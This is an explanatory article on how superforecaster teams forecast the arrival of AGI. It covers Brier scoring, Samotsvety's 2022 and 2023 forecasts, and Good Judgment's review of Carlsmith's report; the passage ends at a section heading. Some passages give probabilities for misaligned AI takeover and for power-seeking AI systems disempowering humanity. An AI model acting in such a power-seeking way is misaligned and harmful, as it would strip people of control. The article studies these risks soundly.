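# AGI timeline forecasts by professional superforecaster teams

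## Who are superforecasters, and what does an AGI forecast state?

A superforecaster has an exceptional record of putting accurate probabilities on future events, mostly political and economic ones whose outcomes are known within about a year. The term originally referred to the top 2% of volunteers in a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies funded between 2011 and 2015. Since 2022, teams and panels of superforecasters and other forecasters with comparable records have published probabilities and dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches or beats skilled humans across most cognitive work. Much of these forecasters' appeal is that their accuracy has been measured. Dardaman and Gupta (2023), in *Asking Better Questions*, point out that people usually become recognised experts through reputation, experience and communication skills, none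 of which guarantees accurate predictions.

### The tournament that produced the label

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community, funded five university groups to assign probabilities to hundreds of events of the kind intelligence analysts follow. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Each group could recruit forecasters and combine their answers however it liked, and IARPA scored them all by the same measure. The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran from the University of Pennsylvania, won in all four years (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*).

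The project began its first year with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree and most of them American men. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, work alone while seeing the crowd's forecasts, join a team or trade on a prediction market (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Some also got about 45 minutes of training in probability or in building scenarios. When the year ended, the researchers took the five most accurate people from each of 12 conditions and put these 60, the first superforecasters, into five elite teams. The project picked a new top 2% every year by rank over a season that usually had more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*), which matters because a lucky streak rarely lasts that long.

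### How the Brier score works

IARPA ranked forecasts by Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. For example, a forecaster might give 90% to an election victory that happens and 70% to a ceasefire that does not. The election forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the ceasefire forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, for an average of 0.25. Answering 50% to both questions would also have scored 0.25, so one moderately confident miss cancelled the whole benefit of the accurate forecast.

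Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and so best, when *q* equals *p*. For example, a forecaster who believes 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they state 70%, 0.25 if they state 50%, and 0.30 if they state 100%.

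Published figures from the tournament look worse than this because they use Brier's original formula, which adds the error on "yes" to the error on "no" and so runs from 0 to 2. Halving them puts them on the 0-to-1 scale. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) illustrates the scoring with a person who always states 80% and is right 80% of the time. That person scores 0.16 on the halved scale, which is about the middle of the tournament field. To come near the best superforecasters, at around 0.07, the same person would have to state 93% and be right 93% of the time.

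### Whether the accuracy lasts

One year's ranking cannot separate skill from luck. If luck had put the 60 at the top, their scores should have fallen back toward the average in the second year, an effect called regression to the mean. The 2014 paper found no sign of this, and the elite teams beat every other group by a wide margin. On the halved scale, superforecasters averaged 0.125 in the first week of a question, slightly better than the 0.13 that untrained people working alone averaged in the last week, when far more news was available. Mellers and colleagues (2015) reported in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters' high accuracy held up two years in a row, across hundreds of questions and a wide range of topics.

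Individuals' standing varied more from year to year than the group's did. Drawing on Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, Kokotajlo reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept the status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next, across all forecasters, was 0.65. So about three in ten dropped out of the top 2% each year, though with a cutoff that high, a small drop in accuracy can be enough.

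It is harder to say how much of this is personal talent, because the researchers moved the superforecasters into teams made up entirely of top performers just as they began to test whether the skill would last. The second-year scores come from those new teams. The 2015 paper describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created". The record also comes from short-term questions. Those in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, and whether skill at that range carries over to AGI is a separate dispute.

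### Who publishes AGI forecasts

The pool of superforecasters has kept growing since the tournament ended. Good Judgment Inc., the project's commercial successor, runs a public site called Good Judgment Open with more than 100,000 users, and its top performers can qualify to join the professionals. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) count as a superforecaster anyone who reached the top 2% in a tournament year or whom Good Judgment later added for high accuracy. Most superforecasters came through the tournament. The newer route has no fixed percentile because the company weighs accuracy together with "quality, and other factors", according to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*.

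Four groups come up repeatedly in discussions of AGI dates. Good Judgment Inc. has nearly 200 professional superforecasters, who answer clients' questions together on a private platform. Samotsvety is a small invited team with first-place finishes in another forecasting competition, INFER. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists 16 members, half of whom hold the superforecaster title, so the team overlaps with Good Judgment's pool but is not part of it. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded, puts the same questions to superforecasters and to specialists on its panels. Metaculus is an open platform that pools predictions from the public and also pays selected users with strong records, its Pro Forecasters.

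A deliberating team's forecast is a different kind of evidence from a survey median or the average of an open crowd, even when all three fall on the same year. Good Judgment's professionals work in teams whose members see one another's reasoning, share evidence and revise their forecasts before anyone pools the answers. Deliberation seems to help. When the tournament researchers assigned forecasters at random, those in interacting teams of 10 to 15 beat those working alone in each of the four years. But deliberation also makes the members' opinions less independent, so twelve teammates who agree on a date should not be counted as twelve separate confirmations of it. Mellers and colleagues could improve the average of a large crowd of separate forecasters by pushing it away from 50%, for example from 70% to 90%, because each person held different evidence. This adjustment was unnecessary for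 teams of superforecasters, since the members had already shared what they knew.

On a surveyed panel, such as FRI's current panel, LEAP, each person answers alone and the organisers report the median. This keeps the answers more independent, but superforecasters answer without the teammates who contributed to their original track record. An open crowd differs even more from the original teams because nobody chooses the participants. People who volunteer to answer questions about AI probably follow it more closely than most, which may improve their accuracy, bias their expectations, or both.

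### The parts of an AGI forecast

Dardaman and Gupta break forecasting into three steps: define a question with clear criteria for settling it, state a number, and check afterwards who came closest. The first step takes little work for an election forecaster, because officials declare a winner on a known schedule. No official body declares that AGI has arrived, so AGI forecasters have to define it themselves and set a rule for deciding when a system meets the definition.

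The rule for resolving a forecast can name specific tests that an AI must pass, or it can let judges decide. Murphy and colleagues used judges for a question about general AI progress. Respondents forecast which of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid) the average panelist will pick in 2030 as the best match to the world. Tests are easier to apply, but an AI may pass them all and still lack whatever the forecaster had in mind. Judges can allow for that, but the forecaster must then predict their decision as well as the technology.

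The forecast itself is a cumulative probability, the chance that AGI will have arrived by the end of each year. It can rise or stay level from one year to the next, but never fall. Here is an invented example.

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived | Same chance, assuming arrival by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 2035 | 25% | 31% |
| 2040 | 40% | 50% |
| 2050 | 50% | 62.5% |
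| 2075 | 72% | 90% |
| 2100 | 80% | 100% |
| 2150 | 90% | – |

The middle column gives a 10% year of 2030, a 50% year of 2050 and a 90% year of 2150. This forecaster sees a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2050, and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2150 or never. The 50% year is also called the median year, and it is the date that appears in most headlines. Readers can easily mistake it for the year in which the forecaster expects AGI to arrive.

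Some forecasters instead give dates on the assumption that AGI arrives before a stated cut-off. The right-hand column does this for 2100 by dividing each figure by 80%, the chance of arrival by that year. If *F*(*t*) is the probability of AGI by year *t*, the conditional probability is *F*(*t*)/*F*(2100). The divisor is less than 1, so every conditional figure is higher than the unconditional one, and the column reaches 50% in 2040 instead of 2050. Both columns express the same forecast, but the conditional date is earlier because the calculation leaves out every future in which AGI comes after 2100 or not at all.

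The more a forecaster doubts that AGI will come, the more a conditional median can mislead. A sceptic might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 20% chance by 2100. Half of that 20% falls by 2040, so the sceptic's conditional median is 2040, the same as that of the forecaster in the table, who thinks AGI by 2040 is four times as likely. The sceptic has no unconditional median this century, because they give AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2100.

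Each member of a panel has a curve like the one above, and the panel's median year is usually the middle one of the members' own 50% years. The spread of those years measures how much members disagree, not how unsure each of them is. Murphy and colleagues separated disagreement from individual uncertainty for their expert respondents, across all questions that let people express uncertainty, and found that each accounted for about half of the total variation. A chart of only the members' medians would leave out the individual uncertainty.

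### Why definitions move the date

Some definitions of AGI are stricter than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other forecasters ask about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI could meet the RAND definition years before companies and governments reorganised around it. If a definition includes physical work as well as cognitive work, the date also depends on robotics.

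When one milestone includes another, a consistent forecaster never gives the harder one a higher probability of arriving by any given year, or an earlier median date. For example, AI that can do every job can also do most jobs, so the median for every job can't come before the median for most jobs. The forecaster still has to judge how far apart the two dates are, and the gap can be decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which the RAND report discusses, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labor.

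Some of the 69-year gap looks like an effect of wording. Sarma and colleagues attribute it to deployment, on the view that full automation needs economic adoption as well as capability. That can't be the whole explanation, because the questionnaire told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. The main difference was that one question was about tasks and the other about occupations. Even within a single definition, the RAND report finds that framing can move estimates by 10 to 15 years. One framing choice is whether forecasters are asked for the chance of AGI by a given year or for the year at which the chance reaches a given level. Both questions describe the same probability curve, but people do not answer them consistently.

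Forecasters who define AGI differently can therefore give dates decades apart even if they agree about the technology. But plenty of real disagreement remains. Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

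## What did the Samotsvety group forecast in 2022 and 2023?

Samotsvety published AGI forecasts twice. In September 2022 its members gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. In January 2023 they gave a 31% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2041. The group changed its definition of AGI between the two rounds, which may explain some of the large difference between the forecasts. Most participants in the second round individually put the 50% mark earlier than 2041.

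### How the team formed

Eli Lifland, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere first forecast as a team on Foretell, a public site for predictions about technology and security policy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, ran Foretell as a pilot. In January 2022, Foretell became part of a larger programme called INFER. RAND later took over the platform and has since closed it, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative keeps the scores in a read-only archive.

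According to Lifland, writing for Samotsvety (2022), the founders then invited people who had very strong accuracy records and left sensible comments, mostly on Good Judgment Open, with a few from INFER and Metaculus. Some strong forecasters joined through social connections. Lifland acknowledged that this tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good possible. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a serious danger.

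Members talk on Slack and meet on Saturdays. The journalist Dylan Matthews sat in on a meeting for a Vox profile, which is excerpted in (Roughly) Daily's *Prediction is very difficult, especially if it's about the future* (2024). The members on the call each estimated the probability that China would control at least half of Taiwan's territory by 2030, and their answers ranged from 8% to 24%. Matthews's own estimate was 5%, which he felt was embarrassingly low.

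### The record behind the forecasts

In Foretell's 2020 season, the three founders finished first among the teams, with a relative Brier score of −0.912 against −0.062 for the runners-up. They won again in 2021 with −3.259, against −0.889 for the next team and −0.267 for the site's "Pro Forecasters". A relative Brier score sums, across questions, the difference between a forecaster's error and that of other people answering the same questions, so zero is roughly typical and lower is better. The field was modest, with 152 ranked forecasters in 2020 and 397 in 2021, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Season scores*.

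Ratios of these scores don't mean much, because zero on this scale stands for an ordinary forecaster, not a perfect one. That weakens a claim from the blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted in Samotsvety's *Media mentions*, that the team is "around twice as good" as the next one. Matthews makes a more useful comparison on the same page: the four most accurate forecasters in INFER's history all belonged to Samotsvety, and the gap between them and fifth place was bigger than the gap between fifth and tenth.

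Only three people won the team competitions, though, while eleven made the first AGI forecast and eight made the second. The best evidence of the wider membership's forecasting skill comes from Good Judgment Open. Twelve members list their scores there, and Samotsvety gives the median score alongside each. All twelve beat the median, with Brier scores 18% to 37% lower. Some of that advantage comes from selection, since the founders chose people partly for scores like these.

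Only some of the people behind these forecasts were, strictly speaking, superforecasters. The group's membership page lists four of the eleven people in the September round as superforecasters: Tolga Bilge, Juan Cambeiro, Jared Leibowich and Jonathan Mann. It doesn't list any of the group's three founders as superforecasters.

Almost none of the group's forecasting record concerns AGI or anything close to it. Samotsvety (2023) cautioned that the record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that settle within 12 months. In the comments on the forum version of the January post, *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023), a reader asked whether the group was also making one-year AI forecasts, which would have shown how much to trust the long-range ones. Yagudin replied that he had written down some expectations for the next generation of language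 models but did not intend to share them on the forum.

### September 2022: 32% within 20 years

The first forecast was prompted by two requests. Lifland had mentioned in a book review that the group took AI risk more seriously than he had expected, and a reader asked for the numbers. Separately, the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, asked the group to forecast AGI and its dangers. Lifland surveyed members to answer both, and eleven people responded, including him.

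Most of the forecasters had read a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, though those short of time may only have skimmed it. The group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. About five members had some expertise in AI. This is much more preparation than most forecasters do for a question, but much of it went into a single argument about AI risk that was not mainly about timelines.

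For the AGI questions, the members used the Foundation's definition, which is about economic effects. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) spelled it out in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, two weeks after the group's forecasts appeared. AGI has arrived once AI systems power a transformation as profound as the one that would follow if, for any human who can do any job, some computer program could do the same job for $25 an hour or less. The AI need not be able to do every job. Human extinction would also count.

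| Question | All 11 | The five not highly engaged in effective altruism before joining | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, if no catastrophe comes first | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, if no catastrophe comes before advanced AI | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |

Lifland calculated the middle column to see whether the group's ties to effective altruism affected its answers. The five outsiders gave AGI a lower chance within 20 years but a higher chance by 2100, so they expected it later but were not more doubtful that it would come. They differed much more on danger, giving a takeover a 14% chance, compared with the full group's 25%. The comparison is weak. The five are also part of the eleven, which hides some of the difference, and if Lifland dropped their highest and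 lowest answers as he did for the full group, each figure in that column is based on three people's answers.

The Foundation's own estimates were lower. Nick Beckstead, who supplied the probabilities for its prize announcement, gave AGI a 20% chance by the start of 2043 and 60% by 2100. He used the same definition as Samotsvety, and his first deadline was within a few months of theirs, so the gap between his 20% and their 32% reflects a disagreement about the technology.

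In the discussion under *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, the forum version of the September post, one commenter asked whether a range as wide as 10% to 70% was normal. The reply was that wide ranges are common on questions this hard, because people start from different intuitions that argument rarely shifts, and that a narrow range would have raised a suspicion of herding. Lifland asked readers not to overestimate the precision of the figures and to treat them as "a few data points among many".

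### Pooling by the geometric mean of odds

To combine the answers, Lifland removed the highest and lowest, converted the rest to odds, and took their geometric mean. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A forecast of 10% is odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111, and a forecast of 70% is odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The geometric mean of those two odds is the square root of their product, or 0.509. Dividing that by one plus itself converts it back to a probability of 0.509/1.509, or 34%, compared with 40% for the ordinary average of the two forecasts.

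For *n* forecasts *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the pooled odds are

*G* = [ *p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) × … × *p*ₙ/(1 − *p*ₙ) ]^(1/*n*)

and the pooled probability is *G*/(1 + *G*).

The method measures differences between forecasts as ratios of odds. Moving from 1% to 2% counts about as much as moving from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds. In an ordinary average, the first step would barely matter. The method suits questions where the difference between "very unlikely" and "almost impossible" is informative, but it also lets anyone who answers close to 0% or 100% move the result a lot. Dropping the extreme answers guards against that. If the answers dropped from the 20-year question in September were the 10% and the 70% at the ends of the range, putting them back leaves the result at 32%.

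A superforecaster in the same discussion pointed out that Metaculus and Good Judgment pool forecasts with more sophisticated algorithms and draw on a more diverse crowd, but thought these things mattered less than getting well-calibrated people to put in the effort. The January numbers support this view about pooling, because several methods give almost the same answer.

### January 2023: eight forecasts and a new definition

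Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, asked Samotsvety for updated figures for a literature review it was preparing on when transformative AI might arrive. Members met on 21 January 2023 to discuss the question, and eight submitted forecasts.

This time AGI meant a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test. Judges talk to the AI and to human participants without knowing which is which. The judges try in good faith to identify the AI, and the humans to prove that they are human. Each human participant answers knowledge questions better than 95% of the population and can consult experts. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants. Members knew that the definition was imperfect, and the organisers told them to forecast according to its intent rather than its exact wording.

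| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2028 | 2034 | never |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2025 | 2035 | never |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
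| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |
| Mean | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |
| Median | 31% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2038 | 2225 |

The first nine rows come from Samotsvety, whose numbering skips F2. The medians are simple calculations from the individual answers. "Never" means that a forecaster has no 90% year. This applies to two forecasters, who put the chance of AGI ever arriving at between 80% and 90% because a catastrophe might come first.

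The eight answers for 2030 correspond to odds of 0.64, 0.39, 0.35, 0.54, 0.67, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.30. The geometric mean of these odds is about 0.43, which converts to a probability of 30%. The ordinary mean of the eight probabilities is 30.5%, which the group rounded to 31%. Repeating September's procedure, with the lowest and highest answers (20% and 40%) left out, also gives 30%.

The two averages agree because the members' answers were close together. If a ninth member had said 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds would have fallen to 18%, but the ordinary mean only to 27%.

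### Why 2041 is later than most members said

The newsletter *Future Matters #7* reported that Samotsvety "places 10% on AGI by 2026, and 50% by 2041". The 2041 figure is the average of the years by which eight forecasters each gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. Six of them gave years between 2034 and 2039. The other two gave 2050 and 2060, which raised the average from 2037. The median of all eight answers is 2038.

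Another way to get a single date is to pool the probabilities first and then find the year when the pooled curve reaches 50%. David Atkinson, who co-wrote Epoch's review, did this in a comment on the post by Yagudin and colleagues. He fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's answers and combined the curves using the geometric mean of odds. The combined curve gave a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, 50% by 2043 and 59% by 2050.

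The fit is less accurate at the edges of the range. It puts the 10% year at 2024, although no member gave a date before 2025. It also gives 89% by 2100, well above the group's own 81%, probably because a gamma curve always approaches 100% and so can't reflect the view of two members that AGI might never arrive. The fit looks reasonable in the middle of the range, where a straight line between the group's averages for 2030 and 2050 crosses 50% at about 2042.

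So the same eight forecasts yield 2038, 2041 or 2043. The median, 2038, best represents what a typical member believed. 2042 or 2043 is better for someone who wants one probability curve for the whole team, because the two late forecasters' doubts lower the pooled chance for every year in the 2030s and 2040s. The average, 2041, has no comparable use, and it is sensitive to how late the latest forecast is. If F9 had said 2100 instead of 2060, the average would have been 2046, while the median would have stayed at 2038.

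The mean 90% year of 2164 has a worse problem, because it leaves out the two forecasters whose probability never reaches 90%. Counting them as later than everyone else gives a median of 2225.

All of this is small compared with the uncertainty within each forecast. F5 had the narrowest range of the eight, from a 10% year of 2025 to a 90% year of 2075. F9's ran from 2026 to 2250. The group also published what it called 95% confidence intervals, including one of 2024 to 2059 for the 50% year, but it calculated them from the differences between members' answers, so they measure disagreement and not uncertainty about the date. They are not a very good guide to disagreement either, since F9's 50% year of 2060 lies outside the interval, and the interval for the 90% year begins in 2008, fifteen years before the group met.

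### Taiwan, and who chose to take part

The members wrote that their 2030 figure depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. They thought AGI by 2030 was "roughly 20% more likely" if China did neither, but called this adjustment highly uncertain.

The phrase could mean 20% in relative terms, which would raise the figure from about 31% to 37%, or 20 percentage points, which would raise it to about 51%. The first reading seems more plausible, because the overall probability is an average over futures with and without a Taiwan crisis. If AGI is 1.2 times as likely without a crisis as it is overall, the chance of avoiding one can be at most 1/1.2, or 83%, so members must have put the chance of a crisis at 17% or more. On the second reading, they must have put it at 40% or more. That is hard to reconcile with the 8%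 to 24% that Matthews heard in 2024, even though a blockade is more likely than the conquest he was asking about.

Selection bias is harder to correct for. Samotsvety warned that the members who took part may have been those who find AI interesting or important. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a later review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also describes the group as selected for interest in AI when comparing it with other superforecasters.

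Roughly half of the members did not submit a forecast in January, and their views could have changed the result. If eight absent members had each answered 15% for 2030, the figure for all sixteen would have been 23%. Nobody has published the absent members' views, which may have matched those of the eight who answered.

### How far did the group move?

Samotsvety compared its January forecasts with September's and described the earlier ones as "a bit lower". That is fair for 2100, where the probability rose from 73% to 81%, but it understates the change in the 20-year forecast. In September, the group gave a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. Linear interpolation between January's averages for 2030 and 2050 gives about 50% for the same date. The January probability of AGI within eight years was about the same as the September probability of AGI within 20.

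The group gave several reasons. Members had had more time to think, including about whether they were hearing a one-sided selection of arguments. They had spent many hours using the latest AI systems and watched other people build new applications with them. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in the company. Some members still gave weight to general rules for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, but the group as a whole had come to rely more on direct questions, such as how AI would progress from year to year and how likely a slowdown was.

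That last change would have shifted the dates even without any news, because a forecaster who stops relying on general rules will usually end up with an earlier date. One rule the group mentioned is Laplace's law, which gives something that has failed to happen in *n* years a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) of happening in the next *m* years. AI research got its name in 1956, so by the start of 2023 it had gone 67 years without producing AGI. The law then gives 8/76, or about 11%, by the end of 2030, and 20/88, or about 23%, by the end of 2042. More elaborate versions can give even lower probabilities. Beckstead and colleagues cite one by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, whose central estimate was 8% by 2036.

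It is unclear how much of the increase from 32% to 50% reflects a change of mind about AI, because the two rounds defined AGI differently. In September, AGI had to transform the economy, or the world in some comparable way, while in January it only had to convince judges that it was human. An AI could do the latter and still be too expensive to replace workers, or regulation could keep it out of most jobs. This suggests that the January milestone would come first, in which case some of the increase comes from the change in definition.

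AI could also become economically transformative before it can pass as human. Aogara, a commenter on the Yagudin and colleagues post, argued that judges might still find ways to tell an AI from a person long after that transformation. Yagudin answered that members had forecast the spirit of the definition, so such edge cases should not matter much. Aogara accepted this only in part, arguing that the general idea of AGI itself breaks down once economic impact, danger and particular skills arrive at different times. The instruction to forecast the spirit of the definition probably brought the two definitions closer together in members' minds, but it also makes it impossible to say exactly what the January probabilities refer to.

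Forecasts can vary with the wording of the question. In the September survey, the same eleven people gave a 73% chance of AGI by 2100 and an 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100. The second question used a slightly different definition and assumed that no catastrophe would come first. This eight-point gap is as large as the rise in the 2100 figure between September and January.

The near-term change is too big to dismiss in the same way, and the individual answers suggest a real shift. In September the most sceptical member gave AGI a 10% chance within 20 years, but in January nobody gave it less than 20% by 2030, a deadline 12 years earlier. That member had either changed their mind, thought the new milestone was much easier to reach, or dropped out.

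Some sceptics may have dropped out between September and January, though the line-up was similar. Eight of the ten people the group thanked in January had been among the eleven in September. Cambeiro, Molly Hickman and Alex Lyzhov were missing from the January list, and if they were among the sceptics, their absence alone would have raised the average.

80,000 Hours treats the January 2023 estimates as considerably earlier than the 2022 ones. The members' estimates probably did move earlier, since they said so and explained why. The size of the shift is unknown, though it would have been easy to measure by asking the same people the September question again.

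### No later AGI date from the group

Samotsvety has not published another AGI timeline as a group. As of May 2026, its blog feed contained none after January 2023, and the newest entry was from October 2024.

That entry, Samotsvety (2024), is about catastrophes. Seven members estimated the chance that various dangers would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the following ten. Their estimate for AI was about 10%, with individual answers from 1% to 40%. They gave no date for AGI, but one anonymous member commented that there was about a 40% chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within ten years. That member must have thought AGI by late 2034 was at least as likely, which is close to the group's average forecast from January 2023. One member's figure can't be treated as an update from the team, however. Lifland has continued to publish his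 own dates, which moved later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

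## What did Good Judgment's superforecasters say about AGI in 2022 and 2023?

In May 2023, a panel of Good Judgment's superforecasters estimated a 12% chance that AGI would exist by the start of 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Superforecasters in a separate tournament in 2022 estimated a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030, and about a 75% chance by 2100.

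These forecasts are now dated. The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out, and Good Judgment's panel made its last updates two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Superforecasters on a newer panel have since raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026).

### A paid review of Carlsmith's argument

Good Judgment's project began in 2022 at the request of the Future Fund, the FTX Foundation's grant-making team. The Fund also planned to have superforecasters chosen by Good Judgment check its verdicts in its prize contest that year. It called them "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people", but acknowledged that they had only proved themselves on shorter-term events. FTX went bankrupt in November, and Open Philanthropy took over the project with a $231,000 contract.

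The money paid for forecasts of when AGI would arrive and for a review of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which most of Samotsvety's forecasters had read. Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy, which was paying outsiders to test his reasoning.

Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report between August and October 2022. Good Judgment classed ten as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. Since all 21 were superforecasters, comparing the two groups shows what AI knowledge adds to forecasting skill, which a comparison of superforecasters with AI researchers can't do. The reviewers worked alone at first, and each wrote a review and gave a probability for every step in the report's argument. Seventeen of the reviews are public. The other four reviewers, all AI experts, declined to publish theirs.

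Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the reviewers could challenge one another and revise their answers. Other superforecasters joined them. In May 2023 the company reopened the questions for a final round. Its headline figures are the medians of each person's latest forecast as of that round.

### AGI by 2043, 2070 and 2100

The panel forecast whether AGI would exist by 1 January of 2043, 2070 and 2100. The first and last dates and much of the wording come from the Future Fund's prize contest, so the panel very probably also used the Fund's definition of AGI, which is based on economic transformation and which Samotsvety had used in September 2022.

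The panel's 60% for 2100 matched the estimate of the Fund's Nick Beckstead, but its 12% for 2043 was well below his 20%. The Fund would have considered that difference important, since it had offered $500,000 for any analysis that persuaded it to lower its 2043 figure to 10% or raise it to 45%. The panel's 12% was close to the lower threshold.

The panel and Beckstead also spread their 60% differently over the century. Beckstead thought AGI was about twice as likely to arrive in a year near the start of the period as in one near the end. The panel put 12 percentage points in the two decades before 2043, 28 in the next 27 years and 20 in the last 30, which makes the middle of the century the most likely time.

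A straight line between the panel's forecasts of 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100 reaches 50% in 2085. This estimate of the median is approximate, because Good Judgment did not ask for one and the panel gave no figures between those two years. The 2043 forecast is more informative for planning, because the panel gave AGI a one-in-eight chance of arriving within 20 years, even though the implied median was more than 60 years away.

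### Why advanced agentic AI got twice the probability

Carlsmith's argument starts with a different milestone. He asked whether it would become possible and financially feasible by 2070 to build what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or political strategy. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands reasonably well what it would gain by having power over people and its surroundings.

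The panel's final forecast was an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, twice its figure for AGI by the same year. The two forecasts can both be right because an APS system needs to excel at only some tasks and only has to be possible to build at a reasonable cost, while AGI, as the Future Fund defined it, has to transform the world. But AI that could replace any worker would almost certainly count as an APS system, so the figures imply that if APS systems are feasible by 2070, there is about a 50% chance that AGI won't have arrived by then. Carlsmith accepted that the answers were compatible but left open whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap.

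A headline that superforecasters expected "advanced AI" by 2070 would therefore be accurate for one milestone and wrong for the other.

The original reviewers were also split, which the median doesn't show. Before they exchanged views, their answers on APS systems ranged from 5% to 91.5%. Seven people gave 35% or less, fourteen gave 60% or more, and nobody was in between. The median of 67.5% came from one of the few people near the middle.

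AI expertise explains little of this disagreement. The median was 75% among the experts and 60% among the non-experts, but the experts' answers ranged from 9% to 91.5% and the non-experts' from 5% to 90%. With groups this small, a 15-point difference could easily be chance. Some of the disagreement may have come from differing definitions. One expert gave two forecasts for every question because "strategic awareness" could be defined in two ways.

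### What changed by May 2023

The table compares Carlsmith's probabilities with the reviewers' medians before discussion and the larger panel's final medians. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened, and the first five steps have to happen by 2070.

| Step in the argument | Carlsmith | Reviewers working alone, 2022 | Panel, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
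| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Everything above happens by 2070 | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

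The panel was more confident than Carlsmith that powerful agentic AI was coming, but much less worried about the result. It was less worried because it disagreed with him about whether such systems would do great damage and whether people could stop them.

The rise from 67.5% to 80% on the first step is harder to interpret. Between the two rounds, the reviewers debated the question, new people joined, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, any of which could have moved the median. The rise might also understate how much people's views changed, because the final median includes the last forecast of anyone who didn't return in May 2023.

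Multiplying the medians for separate steps also doesn't give a coherent forecast, because no single forecaster has to hold all of the median views at once. The product of the panel's six final figures is about 0.2%, but its direct estimate for the whole argument was 1%.

### The tournament: two questions and two dates

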